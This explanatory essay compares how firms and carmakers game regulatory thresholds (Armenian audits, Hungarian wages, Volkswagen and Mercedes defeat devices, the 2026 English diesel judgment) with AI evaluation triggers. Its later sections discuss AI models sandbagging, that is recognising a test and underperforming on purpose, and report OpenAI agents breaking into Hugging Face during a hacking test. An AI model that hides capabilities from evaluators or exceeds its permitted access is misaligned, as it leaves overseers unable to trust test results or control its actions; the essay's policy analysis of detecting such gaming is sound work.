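Audits come closest to directly checking what firms declare. In Armenia, firms with annual income above 100 million drams, about $240,000, must use international accounting standards and file taxes monthly instead of quarterly. In *Responses of Firms to Tax, Administrative and Accounting Rules*, Asatryan and Peichl (2016) measured the cluster of audited firms below this threshold twice, first using the income each firm had reported and then adding any income the auditors had found. If the firms had only been hiding income, adding it back should have moved them over the threshold and flattened the cluster.

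The number of extra firms in the cluster fell from 1.98 to 1.23 times the number that one slice of the income distribution would normally hold. Asatryan and Peichl conclude that under-reporting explains 60 to 100% of the clustering, though both ends of that range need to be interpreted with care.

The 60% comes from dividing the fall of 0.75 by the smaller number, 1.23. The fall is 38% of the original cluster, which is the base most readers would assume for "60% of the clustering". Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.6, so chance could account for much of the difference. However, auditors rarely find everything, and any income they missed still counts here as a real response, so in that respect the 38% is a minimum.

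The 100% comes from a rougher calculation. Just below the line, auditors found hidden income worth about 10% of what firms had reported, roughly twice the rate among firms further away. The extra 5% is about 5 million drams. A typical firm in the cluster reports 2.5 million below the line, so its true income would be 2.5 million above it. The calculation assumes that the firm would have earned the same amount with no threshold, in which case concealment explains the whole 5 million gap. If the firm would instead have earned 5 million above the line, its reported income is 7.5 million lower than it would have been, and concealment explains two thirds of the difference.

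A revised version, *Responses of Firms to Tax, Administrative and Accounting Rules* (Asatryan and Peichl, 2017), keeps 60% as a lower bound in the text but drops the range from its summary. Misreporting probably accounts for a good part of the Armenian cluster, but the audits don't seem to establish the share with any precision.

The tax authority didn't choose firms to audit at random, and the result could be distorted if it concentrated on suspicious firms near the line. It doesn't seem to have done so, because it audited firms just below the line no more often than others. Asatryan and Peichl also point out that growing firms cluster strongly, while shrinking firms and firms in public administration and utilities show no significant clustering. This is evidence that the threshold causes the cluster, but it doesn't help separate real responses from misreporting, because a growing firm could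 stay below the line either by hiding its growth or by giving it up.

Audits also changed what firms misreported. In the year of an audit, reported income rose by about 20%, but firms claimed roughly 70 cents more in deductions for every extra dollar of income they reported (90 cents in the 2017 version). An inspector who checks only the number used for the threshold may push the misreporting into another line of the accounts.

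### Hungarian pay that doubled at once

Real changes usually take time because a firm has to find customers, hire people or let them go, but it can change a number on a form overnight. In September 2006, Hungary began requiring employers to pay social security contributions on at least twice the minimum wage for each employee. An employer who really paid less could apply for an exemption but risked an audit, so twice the minimum wage became the default.

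Bíró, Prinz and Sándor (2020), in *Tax Evasion and the Minimum Wage*, followed individual workers through the reform. Of those declared at the minimum wage beforehand, 10.5% of private-sector employees and 19.2% of the self-employed soon had declared earnings of exactly twice the minimum. It is very unlikely that so many people's real earnings exactly doubled at the same time. More probably, they had been earning well above the minimum all along and taking the undeclared part in cash.

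Other details fit this explanation. Public-sector employees didn't respond at all. The jump was larger in industries known for tax evasion and in small, domestic and less productive companies, and it clustered within particular firms and areas. The concentration of earnings at the new default also shrank in later years, probably because employers became less afraid of audits. Declared pay can easily fall again, but large numbers of workers would hardly accept a real cut of that size.

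Some employers may instead have switched from truthful to false reports. A business that really paid the minimum wage but feared an audit could have declared double that amount to avoid applying for the exemption. The pattern across industries makes this unlikely as the main explanation, but it may account for some of the 10.5%. The figure also leaves out some employers, such as those who paid cash on the side and applied for the exemption anyway.

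Bíró and colleagues estimate that the reform also caused about 2% of private-sector employees to leave formal employment. This effect is harder to classify, because someone who lost a job and someone who kept it but went entirely off the books look the same in payroll records. They treat the departures mainly as a move into informal work. If some of these people did lose their jobs, a measure against misreporting also caused a real response. The French comparison has a similar problem, because a worker paid wholly in cash appears in neither the tax return nor the payroll records. However, Askenazy and colleagues think undeclared work is limited in France.

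### Looking for real responses

The same tests can also point to a real response. Asatryan and Joulfaian studied clustering in Armenian firms' charitable donations and found that it didn't depend on whether auditors had examined a firm, or on whether the firm turned out to owe tax. If firms were inventing donations, one would expect the cluster to look different among those that had passed an audit. They conclude that the response is probably real. This contrasts with the cluster at 100 million drams, which was studied in the same country with a similar test.

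Some of the best-known evidence for real responses has held up less well. Garicano and colleagues found that in French firms just below 50 employees, annual hours per worker rise from about 1,650 to 1,710, and investment per worker also rises. We would expect both increases if firms avoided hiring a 50th employee by having their staff work longer or by buying machines. The researchers add that firms have no reason to lie about hours or investment.

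That may be true, but each of these figures is per worker, so it also depends on the headcount. Suppose a firm employs 51 people but declares 49. If all their hours are recorded and divided by the declared headcount, hours per worker will appear 4.1% higher than they are. Garicano and colleagues found a rise of 3.6%. Evidence of this kind is convincing only if the headcount comes from a source that the firm didn't manipulate.

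Growth rates have the same weakness, because a firm can appear to have stopped growing when only its declared headcount has stayed the same. In the data that Garicano and colleagues used, 12% of firms with 49 employees still had 49 a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52 that stayed the same size. When Askenazy and colleagues measured growth from payroll records instead, they found that firms declaring 49 employees were growing about as fast as firms that had declared 50 or more.

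There is still some sign of a real response in France. Growth measured from payroll records varies slightly less among firms just below the threshold than among those just above, which Askenazy and colleagues take as a hint that some firms adjust their true size. They also followed firms with 50 to 54 actual employees, comparing those that declared fewer than 50 with those that didn't. The two groups grew at similar rates afterwards. But the under-declaring firms had been growing much faster before, and might have kept more of that lead without the threshold, so the researchers rightly draw no causal conclusion.

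A business can also split into two legally separate companies that the same owner runs, producing as much as before. Each company is truthfully small, so this is neither misreporting nor a real reduction. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention anecdotal evidence of splitting in Spain and a study that found it in Japan. Garicano and colleagues checked for it in France by examining independent firms and members of larger groups separately. The break at 50 employees appeared in both groups, and they found no surge of newly founded firms just below the threshold, so splitting can't be the main explanation there.

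Real responses can also occur without producing a cluster. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of labour rules in Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that together found slower growth just under the threshold but little effect on the distribution of firm sizes. They suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor employment data may have obscured the effect. A firm that slows its growth at 46 employees because it anticipates the threshold is making a real response, just like one that stops at 49, but its response is much harder to detect.

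### What a cluster can measure

To measure a cluster, economists have to estimate how many firms would have been there anyway. They divide the distribution into narrow slices, ignore the slices around the threshold, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. The curve then gives an expected number of firms for each of the slices that they left out. The usual measure, which Asatryan and Peichl also used, is

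b = Σ(cᵢ − ĉᵢ) / (Σĉᵢ / N)

where cᵢ is the actual number of firms in slice i, ĉᵢ is the number on the fitted curve, and N is the number of slices in the cluster. The top of the fraction counts the extra firms and the bottom is the number that one slice would normally hold.

The estimate of b depends on the curve used to represent the distribution without the threshold. Suppose that 140 firms fall in the slice just below a threshold and about 100 in each slice further away. A flat curve gives 40 extra firms and a b of 0.4. But if the distribution without the threshold would have had a gentle hump at that point, with 120 firms in the slice, there are only 20 extra firms and b is 0.17. Data collected with the threshold in place can't show directly which curve is right, however many firms they cover.

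Researchers can tell much more easily whether a threshold causes a cluster when the threshold moves. When Armenia raised its threshold from 60 to 100 million drams in 2009, the cluster moved with it and became more pronounced over the following years. If firms simply preferred round numbers, they would also have clustered at 100 million before 2009. Most thresholds don't move, so researchers can only try different curves and see how much the estimate changes. It changed little in Spain, where Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that firms near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average. Other reasonable choices gave between €89,000 and €108,000.

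That average includes the many firms that didn't respond. Some reported slightly more than €6 million even though they could have escaped the closer monitoring by reporting a little less. Allowing for these firms, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that the firms that did respond reduced their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000. The lower estimate is based on the share of firms that stayed just above the line, which they use to measure how many were unable or unwilling to move. The upper estimate is based on the point where the actual distribution rejoins the fitted curve, at about €6.5 million. The two estimates differ by almost a factor of two, even with a stable curve.

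Misreporting can also distort the part of the distribution used to fit the curve. The method assumes that firms outside the excluded slices are where they would be without the threshold. But some French firms with 70 employees declare 49, so they are missing from a range that seems too far from the threshold to be affected. A curve fitted through that range will be too low.

A single cluster may reflect several rules. A French firm that reaches 50 employees takes on new duties, but it may also lose subsidies and tax exemptions meant for small businesses. The size of a cluster can also depend on economic conditions. The Spanish threshold stayed at €6 million after 2007, but the 2013 version of the study found a much smaller cluster during the recession of 2008 to 2011 than in the boom before it.

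Estimating the cost of a rule from a cluster requires further assumptions. Garicano and colleagues had to choose how quickly the extra output from each added worker shrinks as a firm grows, and across the values they tried, the implied tax on labour ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%. The estimated loss of GDP was more stable, at 3.4% in their main case and 3.3% with one of the more extreme values. To estimate how sensitive Armenian firms were to the cost of complying with the rules, Asatryan and Peichl had to assume both how large that cost was and how much it rose at the threshold. Depending on these assumptions, the same cluster gave elasticities between 0.13 and 2.35.

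## Emissions tests and defeat devices

Car emissions limits are also thresholds, since a manufacturer can sell a new model only if it stays below them in an official test. The manufacturer can pass by building a car that is always clean, which is a real response, or one that is clean mainly during the test, which is misreporting. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the test in 11 million diesel vehicles. It has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a news report by Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad.

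### How software can recognise a test

In an official test, the car stays in place with its wheels turning on rollers while a driver follows a set sequence of speeds. The US city sequence lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators publish the sequence and the laboratory conditions so that independent laboratories can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that publication also lets manufacturers program a car to behave differently during the test. The engine's computer already measures speed, temperature and pedal position, so it has most of the information needed to distinguish a test from an ordinary trip.

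Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into two parts. One monitors the car for signs that it is not being tested, and the other then changes how the engine runs.

The monitoring can be crude. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because testers kept it off. The richer mixture dealt with a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. General Motors had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars. Many drivers also leave the air conditioning off, so it is a poor guide to whether a car is in a laboratory. These mistakes don't harm the manufacturer, because they only make the car run cleaner on the road. The car could fail the test only if it left test mode in the laboratory.

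Volkswagen's software worked on the same principle but was far more elaborate. It put the car in test mode when the engine started, as long as temperatures and air pressure were within limits wide enough to include most ordinary starts. It then compared the distance travelled with the time since the car had set off. For each test profile, a pair of curves gave the shortest and longest distances consistent with that test at each moment. A driver who joins a motorway and covers 18 km in ten minutes, for example, has already gone further than the whole US city sequence. Once the car was outside every pair of curves, the software switched to road mode.

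This distance check first appears in a software version from May 2007. Later versions had seven pairs of curves and then, from 2009, ten. For three of the ten, the software also checked the steering wheel, which a driver on rollers has no reason to turn. If the wheel was more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, the software ruled out those three pairs.

The engine ran on different settings in the two modes, including different settings for exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. Recirculation lowers the combustion temperature and reduces emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which can aggravate asthma and other respiratory illnesses. But it also produces more soot and uses more fuel. The soot collects in a filter that had to last 120,000 miles in the US, and New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's would last only 50,000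 miles under normal load. Volkswagen therefore had a reason to weaken its NOx controls outside tests.

### From road tests to the software

Repeating the official test could not expose the cheating, because the car switched to its cleaner settings each time. Researchers at West Virginia University worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, to measure emissions on the road. They found far more NOx than the laboratory results had shown. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a 2015 announcement from California's air regulator (CARB) and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), credits their work with prompting both agencies to investigate. After the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices.

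On the road, Volkswagen's 2.0-litre diesels emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, and its 3.0-litre diesels up to nine times, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the US, starting with the 2009 model year, so official tests had missed the device for about six years. The company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

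Road measurements provided an independent check on the laboratory tests, much as payroll data did in France. They are harder to interpret than a headcount because a car's emissions change with speed, temperature and load, so a higher figure on the road is not in itself evidence of cheating. In Volkswagen's case the gap was very large, and the company's admission removed any remaining doubt.

Contag and colleagues later wrote a program that searched firmware, the software stored in an engine computer, for the curves Volkswagen had used to recognise tests. They found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images (44%), spanning eight years and over a dozen models. The share of cars with a device may differ, because each image is one version of the software and many versions may belong to the same model. The researchers also took the images from Volkswagen's repair portal and car-tuning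 forums instead of sampling the market at random. They call the devices "potential" because their program found the code for recognising a test but automatically confirmed its effect on only one part of the engine's controls.

They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Bosch supplied the engine computers to both Volkswagen and Fiat, and the researchers report strong evidence that it created both devices and that the two carmakers then enabled them in their cars.

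The researchers could run this search because they had unofficial copies of Bosch documents that named the settings and explained what each one did. The same program could have missed a device built differently. Nobody has comparable documentation for the billions of numbers inside an AI model, so inspecting a model for signs that it recognises tests is much harder.

### Lawful tuning and false fuel savings

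A manufacturer can also make a car perform better in the laboratory than on the road without a defeat device. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe how carmakers prepared vehicles for the European fuel-consumption test by removing optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks, taping over seams in the bodywork and over-inflating the tyres. European rules didn't expressly forbid submitting modified cars. These changes give a car a better official rating than a buyer's car will achieve, even though the tested car doesn't detect the test or change its behaviour afterwards.

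Reynaert and Sallee measured the effect using fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands over twelve years. At each fill-up, the card recorded how much fuel the driver bought, and the driver entered the car's mileage. Reynaert and Sallee used these records to calculate how much fuel each model used on the road, then compared that with its laboratory rating.

The gap between fuel use on the road and in the laboratory was small and fairly stable for cars made before 2007, although manufacturers already had to show the laboratory rating on labels and in advertisements. From 2007, European governments began to base emissions limits and car taxes on that rating. The gap then grew quickly, and cars from the 2014 model year used over 50% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. The timing is good evidence that the rule caused the change in the reported figure, as it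 was for the Hungarian pay that doubled overnight.

Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured improvement since the policies began was false. For example, if a car's official consumption falls from 6 to 5 litres per 100 km but its consumption on the road falls only from 7 to 6.65, the official saving is 1 litre and the real saving is 0.35 litres, so 65% of the official saving is false. They value the difference between apparent and actual emissions cuts across Europe from 2010 to 2014 at $1.2 billion a year, assuming each ton of carbon does $40 of damage.

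Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the gap too large in every year, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew unless their driving also changed. The gap would also grow somewhat without gaming, but far too little to explain a gap of over 50%. If air conditioning adds half a litre to a car's consumption on the road, the gap rises from about 8% to 10% as the laboratory figure falls from 6 to 5 litres.

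The 65% counted as "false" need not be illegal. It includes taped seams, fuel-saving technology that works unusually well at the speeds used in the test, and possibly engines tuned to those speeds. Researchers can't use the fuel records to distinguish these methods from one another or from a defeat device.

Reynaert and Sallee also find that car buyers often gain from the gaming, even when it fools them. Without a limit on emissions, gaming harms buyers because they choose cars that burn more fuel than they expect, and pay more because the cars look more efficient than they are. When manufacturers must meet a strict limit, gaming lowers prices instead. An honest manufacturer has to steer customers towards efficient models that many of them like less. A manufacturer that games the test avoids part of this cost and passes some of the saving on to buyers. In simulations of the European market,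 buyers gained roughly ten times as much from lower prices as they lost by choosing the wrong car.

This result leaves out the damage from the extra emissions, and Reynaert and Sallee don't argue that gaming is good for society. But it suggests that regulators can't rely on customers to expose gaming. A Spanish firm's customers may reveal its hidden sales through their own invoices, whereas car buyers had no matching record and benefited from lower prices. An AI developer's customers could be in a similar position to the car buyers if they get better models because the developer avoided a halt.

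The incentive to game also depends on competitors. In the simulations, introducing the limit roughly tripled the profit a single manufacturer could make by gaming while all others stayed honest.

### Changing one condition at a time

Testers who can't read a car's software can still look for a defeat device by changing the test. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) sets out a seven-step method for the ICCT. Testers first choose a car and check that it works properly and passes the official test but pollutes more on the road. They then fit extra sensors and drive it repeatedly on roads, on a track and in the laboratory, changing conditions such as the air temperature or the speed sequence. Finally, they compare the results and discuss them with the manufacturer.

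Changing only one test condition makes it easier to see what the software is responding to. For example, testers can start the engine warm instead of cold, turn on the air conditioning, or drive the official speed sequence on a track instead of on rollers. Some of these changes should have little physical effect on emissions, so if emissions jump, the software may be using that condition to recognise the test.

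Bernard and colleagues compare a car's emissions inside and outside the official test conditions. If emissions are low in both, there is little reason for suspicion. If they are high in both, the car is probably faulty. If they are low inside the test conditions but high outside them, the car may have a defeat device. Suspicion is greatest when emissions rise outside the test conditions and stay high after those conditions return. An engine that needs protection from cold air should no longer need it once the air warms up, but software like Volkswagen's, which stays in road mode after ruling out a test, would keep emissions high.

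They demonstrated the method on two diesel Mercedes C-Class models. The C200 passed the official laboratory test with a margin of 15%. In early road tests, however, it emitted 6.5 times the laboratory limit, and the C180 emitted 8.3 times. When the testers drove the same route four times, emissions ranged from 2.6 to 7.3 times the limit and varied with air temperature.

The testers also drove one car for 14 laps of the same route. The car injects a urea solution into its exhaust to remove NOx, and on the third lap it began using more of the solution, as the engine produced more NOx. From the tenth lap it used less, although the driving conditions and the engine's NOx output had barely changed. Temperature and driving style can't easily explain that drop. A timer or a limit on urea use could, but the measurement doesn't show which of these caused it or why Mercedes designed the car that way.

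Engineers have legitimate reasons to vary emissions controls. Recirculating exhaust in cold weather can leave sticky deposits on valves, and injecting too much urea can release toxic ammonia. A manufacturer may also want to save urea so that drivers don't have to refill the tank between services, but this commercial reason is harder to defend. Varied testing can show that a car behaves suspiciously, but whether its design is illegal depends on the law.

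### The legal meaning of a defeat device

The European Union's 2007 emissions regulation defines a defeat device as a design element that senses temperature, speed or some other parameter to change how the emissions controls work, and that makes them less effective in normal use. The regulation prohibits such devices, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. The definition clearly covers Volkswagen's software. It is less clear whether the definition also covers software that reduces exhaust recirculation in cold weather without checking whether a test is under way.

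Around 1.6 million diesel car owners brought this question to the English High Court. The test cases covered 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. In the resulting judgment, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, Cockerill (2026) notes that nobody accused these manufacturers of using Volkswagen's device. The owners alleged about 40 other devices, only about seven of which were said to recognise the official test.

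In Cockerill's account, the owners' reading of the regulation would make a device illegal if it reduced exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10°C, and almost every diesel car of that generation would then contain one. Some manufacturers argued that the regulation banned only true cheating devices. Others claimed such wide discretion to trade one pollutant against another that Cockerill thought they came close to giving themselves "carte blanche" as long as the car passed the test.

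On 10 July 2026 she largely sided with the manufacturers. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense at least one parameter of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during the test than outside it. Owners could not win just by showing that the controls worked less well on the road. Both sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the test, so high road emissions were not in themselves a violation.

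Cockerill could infer such a purpose from how a device worked, without a confession. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), a later judgment in the same litigation, summarises her reasoning on the two devices she found illegal. One was a Mercedes device that controlled engine coolant temperature. It responded to air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure, and within the temperature range of the official test, its timer kept it running for slightly longer than the test lasted. Mercedes's expert had no credible explanation for this design.

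The other device, used in some Peugeot and Citroën cars, split the main fuel injection into two parts. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But all the conditions that activated it coincided with the most demanding part of the official test, and in a road test it ran for only one second. She concluded that it was designed to give its greatest benefit in the laboratory.

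She also worked out what would have happened under a broader definition, in case a higher court disagreed with her. Constable lists the results for four of the five manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Alleged devices | Illegal under the narrow definition | Illegal under the broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

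Ford won on every allegation under the narrow definition. The judge found illegal devices in three of the 20 sample cars. By the owners' count, the broader definition would have raised that to 12. Most of the allegations would still have failed. Many devices operated only outside normal driving conditions, and Cockerill took normal conditions to mean temperatures of 3 to 30°C, altitudes up to about 600 metres and no more than 95% of the car's torque or engine speed range. In other cases, the owners had not proved that the device made the emissions controls less effective. According to the court's summary, this is difficult to prove because testing is hard to interpret and no method of isolating one device's effect was entirely satisfactory.

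The Mercedes row appears to cover two different devices. The device that the judge found illegal was in one sample car, but Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Diesel Emissions litigation* (2026), a note from barristers who represented Mercedes, describes the device caught by the broader definition as being in two cars. A rule about effects can thus cover a device that was never meant to cheat. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the owners, adds that the judge was not persuaded that the illegal coolant device had affected NOx emissions in the car tested, so a rule about purpose can cover a device with no proven effect on emissions.

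EU courts use a broader definition. In *GSMB Invest* (case C-128/20), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that software was a defeat device if it kept emissions within the limits only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. English courts no longer have to follow EU rulings from after Brexit, though they will almost always do so when a ruling follows from an earlier, binding one. The law firm Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) explains that Cockerill declined to follow *GSMB Invest* because she thought it rested on a factual error by the referring court and on flawed legal reasoning. Fountain Court, whose barristers represented Peugeot-Citroën, reports in *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026) that she also thought her court was better placed to interpret the regulation after hearing so much technical evidence. Leigh Day objects that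 Great Britain now allows devices that would probably be illegal across the EU.

The English definition could still change. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal on 8 October. They can still apply directly to the Court of Appeal, and their lawyers intend to, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). News outlets do not appear to have reported a decision from that court by early December. In August, Constable paused the cases against the other lead manufacturers while the owners sought an appeal, but he let the trial on compensation from Mercedes go ahead. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

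### Intent and gaps in AI evaluations

Regulators writing a rule on AI evaluations would face the same choice of whether to require proof of intent or only proof of a gap. They could prohibit developers from making a model perform worse when it detects a test, or they could treat any large gap between a model's score and its real ability as a violation, whatever the cause.

If a regulator only had to prove a gap, it would not need to establish what anyone at the company intended, and the rule would cover both sandbagging and weak testing. But a better test can nearly always find more capability, so honest developers would often be in violation too. Similarly, the owners' reading of the emissions regulation would have made almost every diesel car illegal. To avoid putting honest developers in violation, the rule would have to state how large a gap is acceptable and how much effort an outside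 tester may use to find it. Cockerill's limits on temperature, altitude and engine load served a similar purpose for cars.

A rule based on intent would spare developers who made honest mistakes, but also those who chose weak tests. A developer that gives its model poor tools and little computing time hasn't programmed it to recognise a test. It is more like a carmaker that tapes over the seams of a test car. If the law punished only cheating in which the product detects and responds to a test, weak testing would be the obvious alternative.

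The English judgment suggests a partial solution: inferring purpose from how closely the behaviour matches the test. If a model answered difficult chemistry questions well in ordinary use but failed when the same questions appeared in the format of a known evaluation, that match would be the same kind of evidence as Mercedes's timer. Testers could look for it by varying one feature of the evaluation at a time. But somebody at Mercedes must have set the timer, while a model might learn to underperform without anyone at the developer choosing that. A court might still find a purpose if it looked only at how the model operated, but it might not if it wanted evidence of human intention.

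Legislators could avoid much of this problem by applying a capability trigger to the model's real ability instead of its test result, as the bill from Sanders and Casar does. The diesel owners had to prove that a defeat device existed because the limits applied only in the test. Europe has since added an on-road procedure to its approval process. With a trigger based on real ability, intent might matter mainly for the size of the penalty. The regulator would still have to prove the ability, and a good hiding method would make that harder.

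The burden of proof could also be divided. In the English case, the owners had to prove that a device reduced the effectiveness of the emissions controls, and the manufacturer then had to prove that any exception applied, such as the one for protecting the engine. Similarly, an AI regulator could have to show a gap, and the developer would then have to explain it. This seems reasonable because the developer has the training records and knows which tests it ran.

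Volkswagen's cars looked cleaner under test than they were on the road, whereas a sandbagging AI model looks weaker than it is. To pass, a Volkswagen had to run cleanly for the whole test, so the result proved that its emissions controls could work, but a sandbagging model only has to fail, which any model can do. Mistaking ordinary use for a test could hurt an AI developer more than a carmaker, because the model would give its users worse answers. But most users would never notice if the model underperformed only at a narrow task, such as designing weapons.

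The West Virginia researchers could also measure the excess NOx directly, because the cars emitted it whenever they were on the road. An AI model's hidden ability may produce nothing to measure until someone uses it, and a developer could use it only inside the company. Observing the model in ordinary use may therefore not be enough, and testers may have to elicit the ability themselves.

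## Real restraint near an AI trigger

A French firm that truly stops at 49 employees has 49 people in its payroll records as well as on its tax return. Similarly, an AI developer showing real restraint would limit training so that its model's ability, and not just its score, stays below the trigger. It could do this by stopping training or by leaving out one dangerous ability. If it instead keeps the model from the public, or stays under a limit on something easier to measure, such as computing power, the model's ability may keep growing.

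### Stopping training

OpenAI interrupted some of its training in the summer of 2026 as a model approached one of the company's own triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches the lower level, High, the company must have safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches the upper level, Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards and security controls. A model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

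In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then spent two weeks making its research computers more secure, and meanwhile paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in its next model, Astra. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller runs continued.

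The large run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI declared that Astra was indeed Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3.

This was a real response, because OpenAI changed what it trained and when. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. But Astra still ended up above the trigger, and the public had access to it 27 days after OpenAI first said it might be. The two-week pause also followed a break-in that didn't involve Astra, so it is better evidence that an accident can interrupt training than that a test result can.

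The hold on the large run is harder to judge. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear how far the run had got before the hold. If the run wasn't ready, holding it back would have been a small sacrifice.

### Removing one dangerous ability

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to limit one ability, hacking, in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, after which anyone could download and modify the model and Moonshot could not recall it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training. The company traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

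Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for Moonshot's models and for an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

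| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot measured this by training and testing a version without the removal, whereas economists have to estimate what a firm would have done without a threshold. Outsiders can't check the figures, but a company that only wanted to look safe would probably not have published a score of 81%.

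The removal caused a real but small reduction in ability. Without it, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A model that can repair complex software probably already has much of the ability needed to attack it. Moonshot also kept improving the model in other ways, so the removal would not have affected a rule that halted development at some level of general ability.

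Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), was to keep its downloadable models from pushing forward the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". This isn't a fixed level of safety either, because the limit rises whenever somebody else releases a stronger model. On Moonshot's test, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from 4.8 points above DeepSeek's model to 4.7 points below it. A firm staying just under a threshold would show the same pattern, although one model isn't enough evidence that Moonshot was aiming for that position.

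Government tests also suggest that Kimi's hacking ability grew considerably. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares K3.1 Pro with a closed model that Anthropic released in June. The two performed about equally well on three new simulated networks, which no open-weight model had managed before. These networks differ from the one used for K3, so the results don't measure the growth exactly.

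Anyone with the weights can also train K3.1 Pro further on security material, which might restore the missing points fairly easily. The bill from Sanders and Casar covers systems that "can easily be modified" to have a banned ability, so a removal that easy to undo would not get a developer below the trigger.

### Keeping a model from release

OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, which it had not released, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. When OpenAI released Astra, it initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

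Delays like these keep a dangerous ability away from criminals and give defenders time to fix their software. But the developer can still use the model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June. If the danger is that AI will speed up AI development, a developer can bring that danger closer by using a model internally, even if no customer has access to it.

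Holding back a release also does not protect outsiders from the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking one of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI's framework accounts for this risk by requiring safeguards during development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### Staying under a compute limit

If a rule limits training compute, a developer that uses less compute has made a real response, since it has changed the quantity the rule measures. But its models may still become more capable, and the limit exists because of what those models might do. A French firm can similarly stay at 49 employees and buy a machine, but this doesn't defeat the purpose of the French rules, which concern the treatment of employees.

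A model can become more capable without a larger initial training run. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more of the training that follows that run. A rule that counted only the initial run would treat the two models as identical, although K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of the hacking tasks. Regulators can close this gap by adding up the operations from every stage of training.

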